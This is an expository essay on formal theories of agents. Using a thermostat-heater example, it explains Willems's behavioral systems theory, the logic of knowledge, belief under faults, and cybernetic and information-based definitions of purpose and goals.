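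Rules are short because they leave out the cases in which nothing special happens, but this can hide a decision about how to handle those cases. The heater could have just two rules, one that switches it on after a low reading and one that switches it off after a high one. Neither applies to a mid reading, so the same rules can describe two different heaters. If the switch stays as it was when no rule applies, the result is the familiar heater. If the heater is instead off unless a rule switches it on, it turns off as soon as the room reaches 20 degrees and on again at 19, and the room never gets to 21.

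### Sets of permitted histories

In all of these notations, influence has a direction, because one part sends and another receives, or one part has a state that another reads. In *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback* (1997), Jan Willems, a control theorist at the University of Groningen, argued that assuming a direction is often the wrong place to start. For example, Ohm's law permits a resistor with resistance R only those pairs of voltage V and current I for which V = RI. One can set the voltage and let the current follow, or set the current and let the voltage follow, and nothing in the law makes either of them the input.

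Willems treated a model as an "exclusion law", which permits some of the things that might conceivably happen and rules out the rest. Lynch (2023), in *Introduction to Introduction to Mathematical Systems Theory*, quotes an example from the opening of Willems's textbook: Kepler's laws rule out any planetary orbit that isn't an ellipse. A model of something that changes over time consists of a set of times, a set of values the variables can take, and a set of permitted histories. Willems, in *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, calls this last set the system's behaviour and makes it the central object of the theory. Equations are only one way to specify the set.

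We can write the heater, the room and the laws in this form. For each step t, a history contains the controller's state c(t), the temperature T(t), the action a(t), and the reading s(t) that follows the action.

| Part | It permits the histories in which, at every step t, |
|---|---|
| Law of cooling | if a(t) is idle, T(t + 1) = T(t) − 1 |
| Law of heating | if a(t) is heat, T(t + 1) = T(t) + 1 |
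| Thermometer | s(t) is low, mid or high according to T(t + 1) |
| Controller | a(t) is heat exactly when c(t) is on, and c(t + 1) is on after a low reading, off after a high one, and the same as c(t) after a mid one |

Each part restricts some entries in the history and leaves the others free. To connect the parts, the observer keeps only the histories that all of them permit, which is the intersection of their sets. For example, over four steps starting at 19 degrees, the law of cooling alone permits infinitely many temperature sequences, because it doesn't limit what happens while the heater runs. Adding the law of heating leaves 16, one for each way of choosing between heat and idle four times. Adding the thermometer and the controller leaves two: 19, 20, 21, 20, 19 if the controller starts on, and 19, 18, 19, 20, 21 if it starts off.

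A law in this notation is therefore the same kind of thing as an object or an agent, namely a set of permitted histories. The room is simply the two laws together. The law of cooling has a row to itself, so an observer can use it again for another room or replace it without touching the rest. It does need replacing if the room can get very cold. If the heater fails at 20 degrees, 294 steps of cooling will take the room below absolute zero. A more realistic law is Newton's, by which a warm object cools faster the more it exceeds the temperature around it:

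dT/dt = −k(T − T<sub>out</sub>) + q,

where T<sub>out</sub> is the temperature outdoors, q is the warming effect of the heat supplied, and k is a number that depends on how well the walls keep heat in. This law permits every combined history of T, T<sub>out</sub> and q that satisfies the equation. An unheated room now settles at the outdoor temperature.

The heat supplied to the room need not be an input. In an example about a metal bar, Willems notes that the heat term could come from an outside heater or could be the bar's own radiation, in which case the temperature determines the heat. Similarly, a hot-water radiator gives off less heat as the room gets warmer. In *Remarks on Modeling Interconnected Systems*, Willems writes a thermal connection between two bodies as two equations, T<sub>1</sub> = T<sub>2</sub> and Q<sub>1</sub> + Q<sub>2</sub> = 0, without specifying which body supplies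 the heat. At the point of contact the temperatures are equal, and the heat that enters one body leaves the other.

Willems didn't claim that inputs and outputs are always a mistake. He notes that for an important class of systems, those that obey linear differential equations with constant coefficients, the variables can always be sorted into free inputs and outputs that depend on them. For logic devices, the direction from input to output is a physical fact. Forcing a voltage on the output of an amplifier doesn't produce the matching voltage at its input. Likewise, a low reading makes the heater's controller turn the heater on, but turning the heater on by hand doesn't produce a low reading. A bare set of permitted histories contains the combinations of readings and switch positions that occur, but doesn't show which brings about which. McCarthy and Hayes's definitions of "can" and "cause"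 depend on this information because they involve disconnecting output lines.

As a partial substitute, an observer can take the controller's set away and look at what the remaining parts permit, such as the 16 sequences above. Adding a controller can remove some of these histories but can't add new ones. For linear systems, Willems shows that a controlled behaviour is achievable if and only if it lies between two sets. The larger set contains everything the uncontrolled system permits, and the smaller contains everything it permits while the variables it shares with the controller stay at zero. No linear controller can remove any history in the smaller set, because every linear controller allows those variables to stay at zero.

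### Why no part is marked as the agent

An intersection is the same whichever set comes first, so the four rows of the table have no order of importance. If the labels and variable names were arbitrary letters, a reader could not tell from the form of the rows which one represented the appliance. The controller and the room each have a state and respond to each other, and people call one of these responses "sensing" only out of habit.

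Willems makes the same point with the device that closes a door automatically, which consists of a spring and a damper. Let θ be the angle of the door, m its mass, F the force of the device on it, and P the force of someone pushing it. The door obeys

m d²θ/dt² = F + P,

and a device with mass n, damping D and spring constant K obeys

n d²θ/dt² + D dθ/dt + Kθ = −F.

Adding the equations eliminates F:

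(m + n) d²θ/dt² + D dθ/dt + Kθ = P.

The device and the door are two mechanical objects bolted together, and they play symmetrical roles. It is natural to call the device the controller, since its purpose is to close the door gently, but it doesn't fit the standard picture of control. In that picture, a controller measures the angle and computes a force. To do this, the device would have to differentiate its measurements twice, which engineers avoid because it amplifies noise, whereas the real device amplifies none.

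Willems still distinguished the controller from what it controls, but held that the distinction is clear only when we know how the system came to exist and what it was for. Virgo and colleagues likewise let the observer choose which system to treat as an agent and what goal to interpret it as having. For the heater, we can make these choices because we know that a manufacturer built it and somebody bought it to keep warm, but the notation doesn't include those facts.

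### Choices that can go wrong

The first choice is where to draw the boundaries between the parts. McCarthy and Hayes imagined two Martians watching people in a room. One sees a collection of people, while the other groups all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another. The first Martian can argue that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and that when the meeting ends, each head stays with its own body and not with the other heads. McCarthy and Hayes also sketched a counting argument. Few automata of a given size split into two parts that exchange only a few signals, so one that does is very unlikely to split that way along a second boundary. They concluded that the usual division of the world into people and things is almost certainly objective.

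The argument is much weaker for small systems, and the heater's cycle is a counterexample. We can divide the cycle into two different parts. One records only whether the room is at 20 degrees, so it alternates between yes and no. The other is the switch, which changes after every yes and stays put after every no. Together they determine the temperature, since a room that isn't at 20 is at 19 if the switch is on and 21 if it is off. The first part acts as a clock that drives the switch and gets no signal back. This division needs fewer signals than the usual one into heater and room, and it fits the whole cycle. It fails when someone opens a window and the room drops to 15 degrees while the heater is on. The real heater then runs for six steps in a row, while the clock would turn it off after at most two.

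The choice of boundary also affects what an agent "can" do. McCarthy and Hayes observed that if the boundary is at a person's joints, the definition implies that the person can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would do it. If the boundary is at the nerves leading to the muscles, the limits of the muscles count, so the person can't jump over the building but can still ride a unicycle. The same error arises with the heater if its heating element has burnt out. The definition implies that the broken heater can warm the room to 20 degrees if the observer counts the element as part of the agent and puts the boundary where heat enters the room, but not if the boundary is between the switch and the element.

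What to make public is a separate choice. In Seel's notation, it limits both what the observer can see and what other objects can respond to. The room is an object like any other and can't use another object's private state, so the heater's heat has to be public even if nobody is watching it. If an observer who can't see behind the heater's casing made everything about the heater private and left only the temperature public, the room couldn't respond to the heat and the heater wouldn't work.

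A state table for an agent is incomplete without the order of events within a step, which can change the result considerably. In Virgo and colleagues' notation, the controller acts and then senses the new temperature. In McCarthy and Hayes's, the controller's next state depends on a reading of the temperature before its action takes effect. If the observer copies the heater's state table unchanged into McCarthy and Hayes's equations, every reading is one step old. From (on, 19), the room then goes through 20, 21, 22, 21, 20, 19 and 18 before it returns to 19. The cycle takes eight steps instead of four, and the temperature ranges over 4 degrees instead of 2. The equations can reproduce the original cycle exactly, but only if the controller changes over at every mid reading instead of staying as it is.

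McCarthy and Hayes, like Virgo and colleagues, let time pass in separate steps, whereas Willems mostly treats it as continuous. If the heater warms or cools the room steadily by 1 degree per minute, its cycle takes four minutes in either kind of time. But an observer who takes a reading only every four minutes may find the heater on and the room at 19 degrees each time, and conclude that the heater runs constantly without warming the room. In separate steps, a simpler controller that heats below 20 degrees and idles otherwise switches once per step, so the observer's choice of step length determines how often it switches. In continuous time, it would switch on and off without limit as soon as the room reached 20 degrees. A designer who relied on the description in steps might not discover that the switch would wear out.

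The last choice is whether to describe the room as random or deterministic. Someone who records only temperatures will find that 19 follows 20 half the time and 21 follows it the other half. The position of the switch determines which comes next, and the observer could work out that position from the temperature one step earlier. Modelling the next step from 20 degrees as a fair coin toss gets the long-run proportions right, but it implies that after cooling from 21 to 20, the room goes straight back to 21 half the time, which never happens in the cycle. Willems complained that engineers often use probabilities in this way without asking what in the physical system would produce them.

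A deterministic description can also mislead. If an open window keeps the room at 19 degrees for a step, the four rows of the table rule out the history that occurred. The observer could add a probability that the window opens, but may have no basis for a number. A set of permitted histories needs no probabilities. It can include histories with the window open and histories with it closed, without specifying which will occur.

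## Saying what an agent knows

An observer who has the heater's table and the rules for the room can list every joint state that can occur. That list is enough to define what the heater knows. Kaelbling and Rosenschein let x stand for any part of a machine, such as one memory cell or the whole controller, and let p be a proposition about the world. Their operator K has this definition:

K(x, p) holds in a situation s if p is true in every situation in which x has the same value as in s.

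When K(x, p) holds, x *carries the information that* p. "Every situation" here means every situation the observer admits as possible.

Suppose x is the heater's controller and the heater only ever runs through the four-step cycle. The controller is on at 19 and 20 degrees, so the on state carries the information that the room is at 20 or below. It is off at 20 and 21, so the off state carries the information that the room is at 20 or above. Neither state carries the exact temperature.

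Suppose the heater can also start in (off, 17), because someone has just plugged it in. The controller stays off while the room cools to 16 degrees. It then reads low and switches on, and the room warms until the pair joins the cycle at (on, 19).

| Controller | Temperatures in the cycle alone | Temperatures if (off, 17) is also a possible start |
|---|---|---|
| on | 19, 20 | 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 |
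| off | 20, 21 | 17, 20, 21 |

The on state still carries the information that the room is at 20 or below, but a single step at 17 degrees means that the off state no longer carries the information that it is at 20 or above. This remains true on every later cycle, because the off state is the same then as at the start. The observer could restore the claim about the off state by counting situations only from the first reading onwards. A designer could restore it by adding a third controller state, "no reading yet", which idles as the off state does. The heater would then behave as before, but its off state would carry more information.

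Kaelbling and Rosenschein point out that the information a signal carries also depends on the rest of the system, including the part of the agent that acts. A low reading by itself means the room is at 19 degrees or less. In the cycle, it means the room is at exactly 19, because the controller always responds before the room gets any colder.

### The logic of K

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, use the same definition for the components of any system, and stress that this kind of knowledge is external. A designer uses it to reason about a component, and the component itself can't answer questions on the basis of what it "knows". Four properties follow directly from the definition:

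- If K(x, p), then p is true. The actual situation is one of those in which x has its present value.
- If K(x, p) and K(x, p → q), then K(x, q). In every situation with that value of x, both p and "if p then q" are true, so q is true as well.
- If K(x, p), then K(x, K(x, p)). Whether K(x, p) holds depends only on the value of x, so it holds in every situation in which x has that value.
- If K(x, p) does not hold, then x carries the information that it does not, for the same reason.

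In addition, x carries every proposition that is true in all admitted situations. Rosenschein and Kaelbling noted that together these properties make up S5, a standard logic of knowledge.

Philosophers call the last two properties in the list *introspection*, though the heater has them without examining itself. The controller is on at 20 as well as at 19, so its on state doesn't carry the information that the room is at 19. This is true in every situation on the list where the controller is on, and for that reason alone the on state carries the information that it lacks this information.

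Many philosophers have doubted that S5 describes human knowledge, since people don't see everything that follows from what they know and are often unaware of their own ignorance. Fagin and colleagues regard S5's properties as uncontroversial for the external notion of knowledge, but they also show that S5 may leave something out. Suppose a robot, Alice, doesn't know whether it is raining. She does know that either it is raining and another robot, Bob, knows that it is raining, or it is dry and Bob doesn't know that it is dry. S5 permits this combination. But suppose also that the robots observed the weather separately, have since exchanged only honest messages, and never forget. If it were dry, neither robot would know it. Bob could tell Alice that he didn't know it was raining, and she would conclude that it was dry. The two would have discovered this by talking, although neither had observed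 anything that showed it. That is impossible, so it must be raining. The argument relies only on Alice's own state, so she knows that it is raining, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The same combination is easy to produce if the fact is whether the line from Alice to Bob works, because this fact affects which messages arrive. Alice sends "Hello", and Bob receives it and knows that the line works. Alice doesn't know whether it works, but she knows that Bob can tell, provided that it does work, and that otherwise he can't. The impossibility argument also fails if the robots can forget, and never forgetting generally requires unlimited memory. A machine with finitely many states, such as the heater, has to forget. The heater's on state is the same on every cycle, so it can't record how many cycles there have been.

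K is also directly connected to action. *Communication Modalities* (Kuznets, 2024) quotes Yoram Moses's principle that if an agent performs an action only when p is true, then it performs the action only when it knows p. If a machine's state determines its action, then it performs the same action in every situation with the same state, so p is true in all of them and the machine knows p. The heater's controller never heats above 20 degrees in the cycle, so the state in which it heats must carry the information that the room is at 20 or below. Any other design that never heats above 20 also needs such a state, whatever it is made from.

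### From descriptions to circuits

Designers build large machines out of parts, so they need to know how the parts' information combines. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, associate each value of a part with the strongest proposition it carries, the one that implies all the others it carries. If one part carries p and another carries q, the pair carries "p and q". In the heater's cycle, a mid reading carries the information that the room is at 20, and the on state carries the information that the room is about to warm by 1 degree. Together they carry the information that the next temperature will be 21, which neither carries alone. Adding a part never removes information, so designers can develop parts separately and then join them.

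Information can get lost when one part computes its value from another's. If one input value carries p, a different one carries q, and a function turns both into the same output, that output carries only "p or q". Kaelbling and Rosenschein call this a form of forgetting. For example, the controller is on after a low reading at 19 degrees and also after a mid reading at 20 that follows heating, so the on state carries only "19 or 20". A function can never create information, because equal inputs always produce equal outputs.

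These rules let a designer calculate what a machine's state should be. Let u be the present input and v the present state, and let M<sub>in</sub>(u) and M(v) be the propositions they carry. Let S turn a proposition about the present into the strongest proposition that must then be true one step later, and let R choose a state to represent a proposition. The next state is

f(u, v) = R(S(M<sub>in</sub>(u) ∩ M(v))),

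where ∩ means "and". In other words, the machine combines what its input and its state carry, works out what must be true next, and moves to a state that stands for this. R may choose a state that stands for something weaker, but never for something that doesn't follow. If the proposition for the initial state is true and the inputs are accurate, the proposition for every later state is true too, by induction on the number of steps.

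Working out f by hand for a robot would be a lot of work, so Rosenschein and Kaelbling automated it with two languages, Rex and Ruler. Rex (Kaelbling, 1987) is based on Lisp, and a Rex program describes a digital circuit with memory. The programmer can use all of Lisp to describe the circuit, but the robot runs only the circuit. Rex had already been used for a variety of mobile-robot control programs, but it required the programmer to think about wires and registers. Ruler, built on top of Rex, let the programmer describe the world instead.

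A Ruler program consists of facts about what is true at the start, what will be true next if certain things are true now, and what else is true whenever certain things are true. The programmer also specifies which conditions the machine should track. The compiler works backwards from each condition and looks for proofs that it will hold at the next step. It uses these proofs to construct an initial state and a circuit that updates the state.

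For example, a machine might track a lower bound on the age of someone called Fred. It stores a bit that indicates whether the bound is meaningful, followed by the bound itself. The value [1, 14] means that Fred is at least 14, while [0, 14] gives no information about his age. If two sources give different bounds, the circuit keeps the larger. If the programmer adds that 18-year-olds can vote, the compiler can produce an output for "Fred can vote" that checks the bit and compares the number with 18.

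The search for proofs may take a long time, but it happens before the robot starts, and the finished circuit updates its state within a fixed time. If the programmer stops the compiler early, the circuit is still correct, though its states may carry less information than they could have. The makers tried Ruler only on several small examples of tracking objects and combining information about them. They also found that they could write programs for which the search grew out of control. Kaelbling accepts that designers should sometimes prefer symbolic representations in the agent itself.

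### What an observer can work out from outside

To apply K, an observer has to know the agent's internal states. Seel's observer sees only public states, and instead works from the set of histories that are still possible. This set starts with every history that fits the first scene and the rules. Each event removes the histories in which something else happens at that point. If the event also satisfies the "if" part of a rule, it removes the histories that don't continue as the rule requires.

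If all the remaining histories give the same next action, the observer can predict what the agent will do. If they differ, the agent itself may have no better information than the observer. It may guess wrong, and the observer can then describe it as acting in error. If the histories once differed on what the agent should do in a certain type of scene but now always match, the observer can say that the agent has *learned* to behave appropriately in such scenes. Seel's formalisation of the changing set of histories has the structure of a logic of knowledge and time, in which knowledge has the same properties as in S5. The observer can then talk about what the agent knows instead of about histories.

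Seel developed this approach for a reactive agent in a Skinner box, a cage in which psychologists reward an animal for pressing a lever. He first proved properties of the agent in a logic of time, and later added a knowledge operator to describe how the agent made mistakes and learned.

A box with two levers illustrates the steps. One lever always delivers food and the other never does. The agent's rule is to stay with a lever that has just delivered food and to change levers otherwise. The rule allows either lever to be pressed first, and either may be the one with food, so there are four possible histories at the start. If the agent presses the left lever and gets nothing, only one history remains. The press was an error, and the observer can now say that the agent knows the food is on the right and has learned what to do. The agent needs only one bit of memory to follow the rule.

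Seel's method can ascribe more knowledge to an agent than the agent's state contains. The heater's temperature is public, so at every step the remaining histories agree on the exact temperature. But the controller's on state is compatible with both 19 and 20 degrees, so it does not record which one holds. An observer who ascribed to the heater everything the histories agree on would be describing the observer's own record. The method is therefore better suited to an agent that retains what it has encountered, or to an observer who only wants to explain why the agent acts appropriately. K is safer for an agent that forgets, but the observer has to examine the agent's internal state.

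### Knowing every theorem

Both accounts have the seemingly absurd consequence that the heater's on state carries the information in every theorem of mathematics. For example, it carries the information that there are infinitely many prime numbers, because this is true in every possible situation. The state also carries every logical consequence of the other information it carries. Logicians call this problem *logical omniscience*.

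Seel surveyed several attempts to build a logic without logical omniscience, the assumption that agents know everything that follows from what they know. Jaakko Hintikka suggested that K might refer to what is implicit in a person's beliefs. Hector Levesque added a separate operator for explicit belief, and allowed "situations" in which some statements have no truth value or contradictory statements are both true. Moshe Vardi objected that Levesque's agents still reasoned perfectly in a different logic, and that real agents don't reason perfectly in that logic either. Fagin and Halpern kept ordinary possible worlds but gave each agent a list of the formulas it was aware of. Kurt Konolige considered this combination a clumsy hybrid.

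Seel thought that for reactive agents, the problem came from assuming that an agent that satisfies a logic must be reasoning in it. A reactive agent is a mechanism that takes inputs and produces outputs. Between an input and the next output, the observer may prove any number of theorems about what the agent knows, but the agent doesn't compute any of them. It "satisfies the logic, but doesn't use it". The observer's logic also needs terms only for the events that matter in the agent's interaction with its surroundings. A logic for the heater has terms for temperatures and readings but none for prime numbers, so the odd statement about them can't be expressed in it.

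The reply is convincing for the heater. Ruler's circuits also support it, because infinitely many formulas follow from one value in a circuit, yet none of them takes up memory or time. But a limited vocabulary doesn't remove the whole difficulty. Suppose a computer stores a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. These primes are the same in every situation in which it stores that number, so its state carries the information of what they are. But the computer may be unable to print them within anyone's lifetime. To predict its output, an observer must distinguish the information a state carries from the information the machine can use. One step in Rosenschein's work on Ruler, translating information from one form of representation into another, can express this distinction. He noted that the resources needed for translation depend greatly on the forms involved, but left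 open how to determine them.

The same difficulty arises with people in ordinary life. When Newell's student misses a consequence of the new axioms, it affects her answers in an examination, so an account based on behaviour ought to cover it. Seel anticipated the complaint that he had solved the problem only for "dumb beasts". He replied that basing any concept of knowledge on behaviour was an achievement, but agreed that the real problem was people. He expected a solution to come from formal theories of how human communities create things like mathematics. Such theories may help, but Seel didn't provide one, and it isn't obvious that one would explain why a particular student misses a particular step.

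### A heater with a broken thermometer

Suppose the heater's thermometer sticks at low, so the controller stays on and the room reaches 30 degrees. The owner says that the heater "thinks" the room is cold. K can't express this false belief, because any information a state carries is true. If the observer admits situations with a stuck thermometer, the on state can occur at 19 degrees or any higher temperature, so it doesn't carry the information that the room is at 20 or below. If the observer excludes those situations, the on state does carry that information, but the definition doesn't apply to the hot room, which is one of the excluded situations.

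One remedy is to let normal conditions determine what a state means and keep that meaning in abnormal conditions. Israel's essay in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore and Israel, 1986) takes this approach. Most regularities depend on background conditions. For example, unsupported heavy bodies fall, but not in a spaceship. If the heater's normal conditions include a working thermometer, then its on state means that the room is at 20 degrees or below, and that state is wrong when the room is at 30. This agrees with the owner's remark. The observer must still decide what is normal, and frequency is a poor guide, because owners would still call a factory's thermometers broken if most of them stuck at low.

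Moses and Shoham (1993), in *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge*, made a similar idea exact by treating belief as knowledge relative to assumptions. They offered several related definitions. In the version that Kuznets uses, with c for "the agent is working correctly", belief is

B(x, p) = K(x, c → p).

Whenever the heater is on, either it is faulty or the room is at 20 degrees or below. Being on therefore carries the information that *if* the heater is working, the room is at 20 or below. A faulty heater that is on at 30 degrees still carries this information, so it believes that the room is at 20 or below, and its belief is false. Whenever the heater is working, its beliefs are true.

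The definition has the awkward consequence that the heater always believes it is working, because "if c, then c" is true everywhere. Suppose the designer adds a fault state, which the controller enters only when it detects a broken thermometer. In that state c is never true, so "if c, then p" holds for every p. The heater then believes everything, including that the room is both hotter and colder than 20 degrees. An observer would more naturally say that it believes its thermometer is broken.

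Kuznets still has a strong reason to want a definition of belief. He and his colleagues study networks of computers in which a faulty member may do anything, including lie and have false memories. They proved that in such a network no agent, faulty or not, can know that any particular event has taken place. Whatever an agent's record contains, it could have the same record in a situation where every recorded event is fake, like the experiences of a brain in a vat. An agent that waited for knowledge would therefore never react to anything. The designer can instead make it act on belief, which leads every working agent to the right action. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) applies the same definition to repairs. One agent generally can't know that another is faulty, but it can believe it, and a designer can use that belief to trigger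 a correction. *Knowledge in multi-robot systems* (2025), which models robots and their environment as state machines, also allows an adversary to affect what the robots observe through their sensors.

Sometimes a better design can restore knowledge. If at most f members of a network are faulty, a message that f + 1 of them send must be true, because at least one sender is working. Similarly, if at most one of a sound controller's three thermometers can be broken, the controller can rely on any reading that two of them share. The observer still has to assume that no more than one thermometer is broken.

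Stanley Rosenschein and Michal Irani replaced strict correlation with probability, as Rosenschein and Kaelbling report. If the room is at 20 or below in 99% of the situations in which the heater is on, the on state is strong evidence that the room is at 20 or below, but doesn't guarantee it. The hot room is one of the exceptions. With probability, however, adding a part can undo a conclusion that another part supports. Suppose the heater has a counter for consecutive steps in the on state. In the ordinary cycle, the counter never goes above two. If it shows ten, the thermometer has almost certainly stuck and the room is far too hot. The on state alone makes "20 or below" very probable, but the on state and a count of ten together make it very improbable. Designers can therefore no longer develop the parts separately and simply join them.

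Rosenschein and Irani responded with "stable probabilities". The designer states limits on how probable a proposition is, given part of the agent's state, and a prototype tool derives a circuit from these limits. The approach suits a heater whose maker has good data on how often thermometers fail, but it offers little to an observer with a single broken heater and no such data. It also doesn't specify how probable a proposition must be before the heater counts as believing it. With a threshold of 99%, a controller for 100 independent rooms could believe, for each room, that it was at 20 or below, although the probability that all 100 were at or below 20 would be only about 37%.

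Seel's observer can also find fault with the broken heater, but by a different standard. The heater keeps heating at 25 degrees, which its rule forbids. The observer can see this without knowing about normal conditions or failure rates, but can't tell from it what the heater believes. A heater with a good thermometer and a jammed switch would break the same rule, and it would be odd to say that this heater thought the room was cold. Seel's notion of error suits ignorance better than false belief. When people say that a robot "didn't know there was a hole there", as in Seel's example, they mean that it lacked information, not that its sensors had misled it.

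To tell the two heaters apart, the observer has to distinguish the reading from the switch. The reading is high and correct when the switch is jammed, but low and false when the thermometer is stuck. Calling the low reading false assumes that it is about the temperature of the room. Someone could object that it is about the position of a metal strip in the thermometer, which would make it true. Israel considered the same question about frogs, which turn and flick out their tongues when a small dark shape moves across their eyes. Israel held that the frog's state means that there is a fly in that direction, not merely that there is a dark shape on its eye, because flies normally cause the state and are what the frog needs to eat.

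Israel also used the frog's needs and actions to decide which mistakes to count. A frog that faces two flies a little apart strikes between them, and Israel counted this as a real error because the direction of the shape controls the strike. The pattern on the eye also carries information about distance, but the frog doesn't use it. Israel therefore thought it capricious to say the frog had a false belief about distance, even when it misses because the fly is too far away. By the same standard, the low reading is about the room because the heater is there to keep the room warm. An observer needs some idea of the broken heater's goal to say what it falsely believes.

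## Saying what goals an agent has

The heater has no stored goal to look up, so an observer needs a definition of having a goal. The available definitions conflict even in simple cases, such as whether a marble that always rolls to the bottom of a bowl has a goal.

### Feedback and error

One definition came out of wartime engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use an aircraft's tracked path to forecast where the aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that this work led to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an essay that became central to the new field of cybernetics.

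The essay considers only what an object does and how this relates to what happens to it, and leaves out its internal structure. It calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal, which is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose of its own in this sense. A clock does not, because it moves towards no final condition, although it serves its owner's purpose.

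Rosenblueth and colleagues then defined a narrower class, in which the object's distance from the goal controls what it does. Engineers call this negative feedback. The heater belongs to this class because it heats when the room is too cold and idles when it is too hot. Even a fully deterministic machine can have a purpose in this sense, because its distance from the goal exists in the present. Scientists had distrusted purposes because a goal lies in the future, so it seemed that a later event would have to cause earlier ones.

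The essay also uses feedback to explain a medical condition. When a patient with a diseased cerebellum, a part of the brain, lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects its errors swings in the same way. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

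Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that their broad definition of purpose was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but thought the concept too useful to give up. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that they had defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, so a motionless object is behaving if others move around it. They had also left "correlation" undefined in their account of a goal, and Taylor took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. In that sense, a clock that runs down at ten past four reaches a final condition correlated with everything else that happens at that time.

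Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science* with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They complained that there was little in their earlier paper to which Taylor did not "emphatically object". The narrower definition already deals with the example of the clock, because the time remaining until ten past four has no effect on how the clock runs.

Goals that don't exist are a more serious problem. The essay requires signals from the goal, but a dog may dig for a bone that somebody has already taken away, and a missing bone sends no signals. The heater doesn't have this problem. If an open window keeps the room at 15 degrees, the heater never gets a signal from a room at 20 degrees, but it still gets a signal that the room is too cold. The dog has no such measure of its distance from the bone, and seems to keep digging because it expects to find it.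 Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* had provisionally defined purpose in this way, saying that an action is purposive when it is determined by its agreement with what the agent expects. This definition covers the dog, but anyone who adopts it has to explain expectations before explaining goals.

### The marble in the bowl

Taylor restated negative feedback as what happens when the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose whatever it is doing, which makes negative feedback very common. A marble in a bowl is an example, because the slope pushes it back whenever it rolls past the bottom. The marble comes to rest at the bottom wherever someone releases it, but few people would say it wants to be there.

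The 1943 essay excludes the marble because it counts only "active" objects, which supply the energy for their own behaviour, as purposeful. The marble gets its energy from whoever lifted it. But the essay also classes a soaring bird as passive because the air holds it up, even though the bird may well be looking for food. Energy therefore seems to be the wrong test. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an account of early cybernetics, calls considerations of energy "immaterial" because what goes around a feedback circuit is information.

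The theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff, in 1950, and the philosopher Ernest Nagel, in 1961 and 1977, looked for a test in the pattern of behaviour. Behaviour is *plastic* if it can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if changes in the system make up for disturbances that would otherwise prevent that end. The heater's behaviour is both, since the heater brings the room to between 19 and 21 degrees from 15 or from 30, and runs for longer if someone opens a window. Unfortunately, so is the behaviour of the marble, which reaches the bottom from any point on the side and returns there after a nudge.

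They solved this by requiring the disturbance and the response to be independent, meaning that the laws of nature by themselves would allow any combination of the two. A room at 19 degrees can have its heater on or off, and only the controller's wiring ensures that the heater comes on. For a marble at a given point on the slope, gravity and the slope allow only one force. Nagel used this argument to exclude a pendulum, which also returns to its lowest point.

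Whether two things are independent depends on what the observer holds fixed. If the observer holds the heater's wiring fixed, a low reading always turns the heater on, so the reading and the response are not independent. But if the observer treats the bowl as adjustable, they can turn it over, and the marble will then roll away from the point it used to return to. The condition separates the heater from the marble only if the observer counts the wiring, but not the shape of the bowl, as something that could have been different.

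### Goals as information

Kaelbling and Rosenschein defined goals in terms of their operator K, where K(x, p) means that part x of a machine carries the information that p. They set aside *static goals*, which are statements that a designer builds an agent to make true, such as "the room stays near 20 degrees". They regarded a static goal as just a specification and thought it somewhat superfluous to ascribe it to the agent. *Understanding Intelligence*, a book on embodied cognitive science, takes a similar view of animals. If animals behave so that food ends up in their nest, an observer may call collecting food their task, but nothing inside them has to represent that task.

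*Dynamic goals* change while the agent is running. If a heater has a dial, for example, its owner can change the temperature it aims for without rewiring it. Kaelbling and Rosenschein define having a goal as

G(x, p) = K(x, p → N),

where N is a fixed top-level goal, which they call Nirvana. In other words, x has the goal p if x carries the information that p would be enough for N.

For the heater, let N be "the next temperature is 19 to 21 degrees", and let the possible propositions p be "it heats" and "it idles". In each state of the four-step cycle, the next temperature depends on what the heater does:

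| Controller | Temperature now | Next if it heats | Next if it idles |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| on | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| off | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| off | 21 | 22 | 20 |

When the controller is on, heating keeps the room in range at both temperatures, but idling fails at 19 degrees, so the on state has the goal of heating but not idling. When the controller is off, idling always works and heating fails at 21 degrees, so the off state has the goal of idling but not heating.

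Half of the outcomes in this table never happen, because the real heater always heats when its controller is on and idles when it is off. The calculation still needs them. If the observer counts only what the heater really does, the controller is never on while the heater idles. "If it idles, N" is then true because there are no cases that could make it false, and idling becomes a goal of the on state. N is also true at every step of the real cycle, so "if p, then N" is true for any p, and the heater has the goal that it should rain. The observer has to vary the action while keeping the controller's state the same, as McCarthy and Hayes did when they disconnected an automaton's output to define "can".

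The definition selects the heater's real action at all four steps. Newell's principle of rationality, given a goal of 20 degrees and knowledge of the latest reading, selected it at only two. At 20 degrees, either action would keep the room in the range, but the heater can be in the on state at either 19 or 20 degrees, and at 19 only heating would keep the room in the range. The result also depends on N. If N is "the next temperature is exactly 20", neither state has either action as a goal, and if N is "the next temperature is below 30", both states have both actions as goals.

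Designers can also use the definition to work backwards from one goal to another. Suppose x has the goal q and carries the information that p implies q. In every situation where x has that value, "if p, then q" and "if q, then N" are both true, so "if p, then N" is true, which means x also has the goal p. Kaelbling and Rosenschein call this the subgoaling axiom.

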